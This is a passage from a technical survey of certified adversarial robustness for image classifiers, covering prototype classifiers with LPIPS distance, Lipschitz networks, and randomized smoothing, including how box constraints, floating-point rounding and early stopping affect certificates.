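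The results are weaker for large ℓ∞ perturbations, even though Voráček and Hein trained prototypes with the ℓ∞ distance for this case. At radius 0.3, they certified 78.7% of MNIST images with PNPC, slightly less than the 80.8% they obtained for GLVQ. The best networks in their comparison reached about 93%, and the boosted trees of 2019 reached 87.5%. Better proofs could raise PNPC's result by at most 0.2 percentage points, because attacks reduced its accuracy to 78.9%.

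### A distance closer to human vision

Comparing pixels works poorly on colour photographs because two pictures of a dog may have almost no pixel values in common. With the Euclidean distance, PNPC classified only 49.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Voráček and Hein therefore replaced that distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that images produce in a fixed neural network.

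To compute the LPIPS distance between two images x and y, one runs both through the network, here AlexNet, an early image classifier, and records the outputs of several layers. One then scales the outputs at each position in a layer to unit length and weights each layer to allow for its size. Joining these numbers for x gives a vector φ(x), called its *embedding*. The LPIPS distance is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.

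In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested how well LPIPS distance matches human judgement. They showed people an original image and an attacked one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

Since LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between embeddings, the hyperplane guarantee applies to them. In place of the box constraint, Voráček and Hein use the facts that AlexNet's outputs are never negative and that scaling puts the outputs at each position on a sphere of known radius. The proof can therefore ignore points that don't meet both conditions. The resulting problem is not convex, but a search over a single number gives a valid lower bound, and this raised the certified accuracy considerably. The proof still allows for many points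 that no image maps to.

The classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%, and its certificates were the first for this threat model. Voráček and Hein compare it with a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against LPIPS attacks. That network had a clean accuracy of 71.6%, which fell to 9.8% under attack at an LPIPS radius of 0.5, presumably also the radius of the certificates. The prototype classifier's certified accuracy is much higher than that 9.8%, although a proved figure is normally lower than one measured under attack. However, the prototype classifier has an advantage over an ordinary network because it classifies by the same distance that limits the attacker. Its accuracy under the same type of attack was 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 40.5% and 70.3%.

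The advantage disappears when attacks are limited by pixel change. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the prototype classifier's accuracy fell to 49% at a radius of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues' network had 28.7% accuracy at 8/255. Any change that flips the class of a certified image must exceed the certified radius in LPIPS distance, so a shift of at most eight brightness steps per pixel can count as a large perceptual change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LPIPS measures what people see. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that training against LPIPS attacks also protected against other kinds of attack, but Voráček and Hein consider it an open question whether LPIPS robustness causes this protection.

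Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the condition under which a robust radius in the embedding carries over to the input. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If the embedding has this property around an input, and the classifier is robust within a radius of ε around the embedded input, then the whole system is robust within ε/L of the original input, because a change of at most ε/L in the input changes the embedding by at most ε. If L is unknown, as it is for an ordinary network, the radius in the embedding gives no guarantee about changes to the pixels.

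A small L is not enough, because an embedding that shrinks all distances also brings the prototypes closer together, which reduces ε. Khan and colleagues penalize the embedding network during training whenever random noise stretches a distance by more than a target factor of 0.032. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the target, and unsampled pairs could be worse, so they describe their robustness figures as empirical. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2, while the versions without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The pixel-based prototypes of 2022 did better, with a certified accuracy of 78.7% at the larger radius of 0.3.

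### Certified networks in 2026

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L can also be certified without prototypes, as GloRob and the other two networks in the MNIST table are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the ℓ2 certificate as the winning class's lead in score divided by √2·L. This follows the same principle as Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 bound, but before training starts, the designers fix how fast the scores can change. They usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, for example with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz too, and classifying an image once also gives its certificate.

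Such networks have improved a good deal on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, Voráček and Hein quoted 58.4% certified accuracy for GloRob, against 41.9% for their pixel-based prototypes. By 2024, Hu, Leino and colleagues had reached 78.1% in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. Part of the progress comes from training on artificially generated images, which added as much as 8 points. Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely, since each doubling of the training set yields only about 5% more certified accuracy. Newer designs, such as LipNeXt, scale to billions of parameters.

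The programs that compute the certificates can still contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRob's reference code that found serious flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that figure allows. This does not show that the 62.8% in the table is wrong. One common source of such errors is a standard method for estimating how much a layer stretches distances. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

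These methods mostly don't work on transformers, the architecture behind most current AI systems. Attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so they can stretch the distance between two inputs without limit. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

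## What does randomized smoothing gain from knowing that pixels lie between 0 and 1?

Lipschitz certificates require a network whose scores can't change too fast. Randomized smoothing works with any network, however large, because the noise limits how fast the vote can change. In 2023, Voráček and Hein called it the only certification technique that scales directly to datasets such as ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's.

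### From a vote to a certificate

The smoothed classifier returns the answer that an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, gives most often for noisy copies of the image. The certificate depends on p, the probability that the base classifier gives this answer for a random noisy copy.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the image of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) alters the decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz bound. Moving the image changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most the distance moved divided by σ, for any base classifier.

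Computing p exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the program estimates it. Levine and Feizi (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*. It uses 64 noisy copies to pick the answer and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p. Researchers usually allow a 0.001 probability that this bound is wrong. If the bound is not above one half, the program gives no certificate, even if the other votes are split among many classes.

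### Two overlapping cubes

Against ℓ1 changes, the standard choice is uniform noise, which adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each pixel. The noisy copies of an image x then fill a cube of side 2λ around x evenly, in as many dimensions as there are pixels. The copies of an altered image x + δ fill a cube of the same size, shifted by δ. As long as no pixel moves by more than 2λ, the share of volume that the two cubes have in common is

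V(δ) = Πᵢ (1 − |δᵢ| / (2λ))

A noisy copy in the common region gets the same answer whichever image it came from. In the worst case, the base classifier gives the top answer everywhere in the part of the first cube outside the common region, and one particular wrong answer everywhere in the part of the shifted cube outside it. The probability of the top answer then falls from p to p − (1 − V(δ)). The decision is safe if the new probability is above one half, which means V(δ) > 3/2 − p.

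It remains to find the change of ℓ1 size r that leaves the smallest overlap. Moving one pixel by r costs r/(2λ) of the volume. Moving two pixels by r/2 each costs r²/(16λ²) less than that, because the two losses partly coincide. The worst change therefore spends the whole budget on one pixel, and the certificate is

r < 2λ(p − 1/2)

Lee and colleagues proved this guarantee in 2019. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues rederived it from a general theory and showed that it is tight when only p is known and the attacker may make any change of that size. Since p is at most 1, the radius never exceeds λ. Certifying a radius of 4 therefore requires noise that can shift a pixel by more than four times its range.

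Yang and colleagues compared uniform noise with Laplace noise, the previous best choice for ℓ1. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Stability training trains the base classifier to predict consistently under noise.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
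| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

The same paper shows that if a certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, the largest ℓ∞ radius at which it can achieve useful accuracy shrinks like one over the square root of the number of pixel values. An ImageNet image of the usual size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its limit is seven times smaller. This limit does not apply to the certificates for trees and prototypes, because they are derived from the classifier itself.

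### Splitting instead of adding

Adding so much noise produces pixel values far outside the normal range, which makes the images harder to classify. Levine and Feizi instead draw a threshold s between 0 and 2λ for each pixel. If s is below 1, it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 in two, and the pixel's value becomes the midpoint of the piece that contains it. With s = 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.25 and 0.7 becomes 0.75. If s is above 1, as it is for three pixels in four at λ = 2, the pixel becomes 0.5 and all information about it is lost.

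An attacker who changes a pixel by |δᵢ| affects its replacement only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives the same guarantee as uniform noise.

The addition is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them. Ordinary images have 256 brightness levels, which leaves only 2λ × 255 distinguishable choices, or 1,020 at λ = 2. The program can run the base classifier on all of them and compute p exactly. The certificate then holds with certainty, and it needs about a hundredth of the usual 100,000 runs. These runs also give the exact probabilities of the other answers, so an image can be certified even when its top answer has less than half the votes. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger certified radii than Yang and colleagues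 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Keeping the attacker in the box

Splitting noise relies on pixels lying between 0 and 1, but its guarantee, like the one for uniform noise, also covers changes that would take them outside that range. For uniform noise, the worst case moves one pixel by the whole budget, so once the budget exceeds 1 the result is no longer an image. Voráček and Hein observe in their 2023 paper on ℓ1 certificates that such inputs are trivial to detect. They derive new certification formulae that account for the pixel range, and report significant improvements in certified ℓ1 robustness. An existing smoothed classifier can receive larger certificates without retraining or a change of noise.

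Knowing that pixels lie between 0 and 1 can lower the p required. Suppose λ = 2, the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1.2, and every pixel is mid-grey (0.5). Without the box, the attacker does best by putting the whole change on one pixel. The two cubes then share 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70 of their volume, and p must be above 0.80. With the box, no pixel can move by more than 0.5. Concentrating the change is still best for the attacker, so the worst change is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), with all other pixels unchanged. The overlap is then 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.95 ≈ 0.727, and p only has to be above about 0.773.

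An attacker can change a black or white pixel by a full 1, more than any other pixel. The next table uses the same calculation to give upper limits on the certified ℓ1 radius at λ = 2 for two idealized images, one with at least three black or white pixels and one that is mid-grey throughout.

| Probability p of the top answer | Without the box | With the box, some black or white pixels | With the box, all mid-grey |
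|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 2.60 |

In this calculation, knowing that pixels lie between 0 and 1 helps only when the perturbation budget is larger than the most a single pixel can change. An image gains nothing if the base classifier is unsure about it under noise, but can gain up to 30% if the classifier is confident. The gain is largest for mid-grey pixels, since a pixel with any other value has more room to move in one direction.

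The calculation also requires independent noise for each pixel. In the deterministic version of splitting noise, the thresholds move together, and the losses from several pixels can add up without overlapping. Spreading the change over more pixels then doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. The box also doesn't help much with Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget, because that guarantee depends only on the length of the change, and an attacker can usually spread a change of a given length over enough pixels to stay inside the box.

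The constraint also matters for attacks. Two years earlier, in *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein had defined the effective threat model as the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies inside the box. They showed how to compute the exact projection onto this set and used it to build a stronger attack, which revealed that earlier work had overestimated the ℓ1 robustness of its models. Accounting for the box can thus tighten both the lower bound on robust error from attacks and the upper bound from certificates.

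### How rounding breaks the proof

All of these arguments assume that noisy copies of nearby images overlap, but on a computer they may hardly overlap. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so some stored numbers can't arise as a given pixel value plus noise. Voráček and Hein exploited this in their work on floating-point arithmetic.

Their example has one pixel and a base classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the input. Noisy copies of 210/255 almost always produce a 1, but noisy copies of 0 do so only 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier outputs 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. These points are 0.82 apart, well within the falsely certified radius of 1.26. That radius comes from a deliberately simple statistical bound, and the bound researchers normally use gives 1.9.

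The problem gets worse with more pixels. Voráček and Hein show that any CIFAR-10 image with at least half its values above 4/255 can be changed by at most 2/255 per value so that its noisy copies are almost entirely different stored numbers. A noisy copy of the original image has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the changed one. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they constructed a classifier that the standard procedure certifies at ℓ2 radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could use such a construction to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance, much as car makers cheated on emissions tests.

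Their repair samples the noisy pixel values directly instead of adding noise to the pixels. After noise and rounding to the nearest brightness step, a pixel can take only finitely many values. The program computes the probability of each value with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, then draws one using random integers. This assumes only access to fair coin flips. In the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

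On ImageNet, drawing new noise this way for every image raises the time per image from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing the same noise for all images reduces it to 8.67 seconds. Each certificate remains valid, but if one fails by chance, others are more likely to fail too. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the certified accuracies of the sound and unsound procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the constructed examples show that such close agreement isn't guaranteed.

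### Stopping the vote early

The 100,000 runs per image are the main practical drawback of smoothing. They are often unnecessary, because a few hundred votes may be enough to determine whether an image is robust at the radius in question. But a program can't check an ordinary confidence bound after each vote and stop at the first conclusive result, because each check adds another chance of error.

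*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses bounds that hold simultaneously for every number of votes. In one version, an imaginary gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p had a particular value. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler does so, the program can rule out that value of p and still keep the error probability at 0.001. A single sequence of bets is enough to test every possible value.

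On CIFAR-10, deciding whether an image was robust at ℓ2 radius 0.5 took an average of 531 noisy copies, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. At radius 2, it took 2,130 instead of 4,623. Voráček also improved the bound for a fixed number of copies. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the standard lower bound on p is only about 0.99993, which limits a Gaussian certificate to a radius of 3.8σ. Adding a random element to the bound makes it as tight as possible. Both improvements work with any smoothing method that estimates p by sampling.

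### Filtering and approximating the noise

One could also use knowledge about valid inputs to discard noisy copies that fail some requirement, then count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows when this is safe for Gaussian noise. The 2023 ℓ1 paper instead restricts the altered image and does not filter the noise.

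Suppose a filter discards nine in ten copies and one label wins 90% of the remaining votes. The smoothing theorem applies to the 9% of all copies that were both retained and given that label. The label's share of the retained copies can change much faster, because a small move of the image also changes which copies are retained. If the retained set is convex, as the box is, the ordinary formula remains valid for the retained votes, but for other sets it can fail. In a one-dimensional example that retains only values below −1 or above 1, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19 at a point just 0.1 from where the decision changes.

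Khilji and colleagues found the same error in a released image classifier that discards copies on which the network is less than 90% confident. By the classifier's formula, 60.1% of CIFAR-10 test images were certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5. A valid calculation, which keeps the discarded copies in the total, certified 32.0%, and smoothing without a filter certified 39.2%. For 12 of 128 images selected in advance, they confirmed that the label changed inside the reported radius. They also proved a sharper guarantee for one family of non-convex filters. It raised the number of images certified at radius 0.2 from 725 to 892 out of 2,000, but smoothing without a filter certified 948. The sharper guarantee therefore helps certify systems that already filter, but the experiments give no reason to add a filter for robustness.

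*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the image, works out how the noise spreads through it, and fits a standard probability distribution to the outputs. The reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 84.3% at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for uniform noise. Certification was also nearly ten times faster.

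The paper describes its certification as statistically sound, but the smoothing theorem needs a true lower bound on p, and a linear model only approximates the network. The certificates are therefore strict only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error. Small errors matter most for confident votes, because a large radius under Laplace noise depends on the tiny total probability of the other answers. Without a bound on the error, the 76.1% is an estimate of certified accuracy and isn't directly comparable to proven figures.
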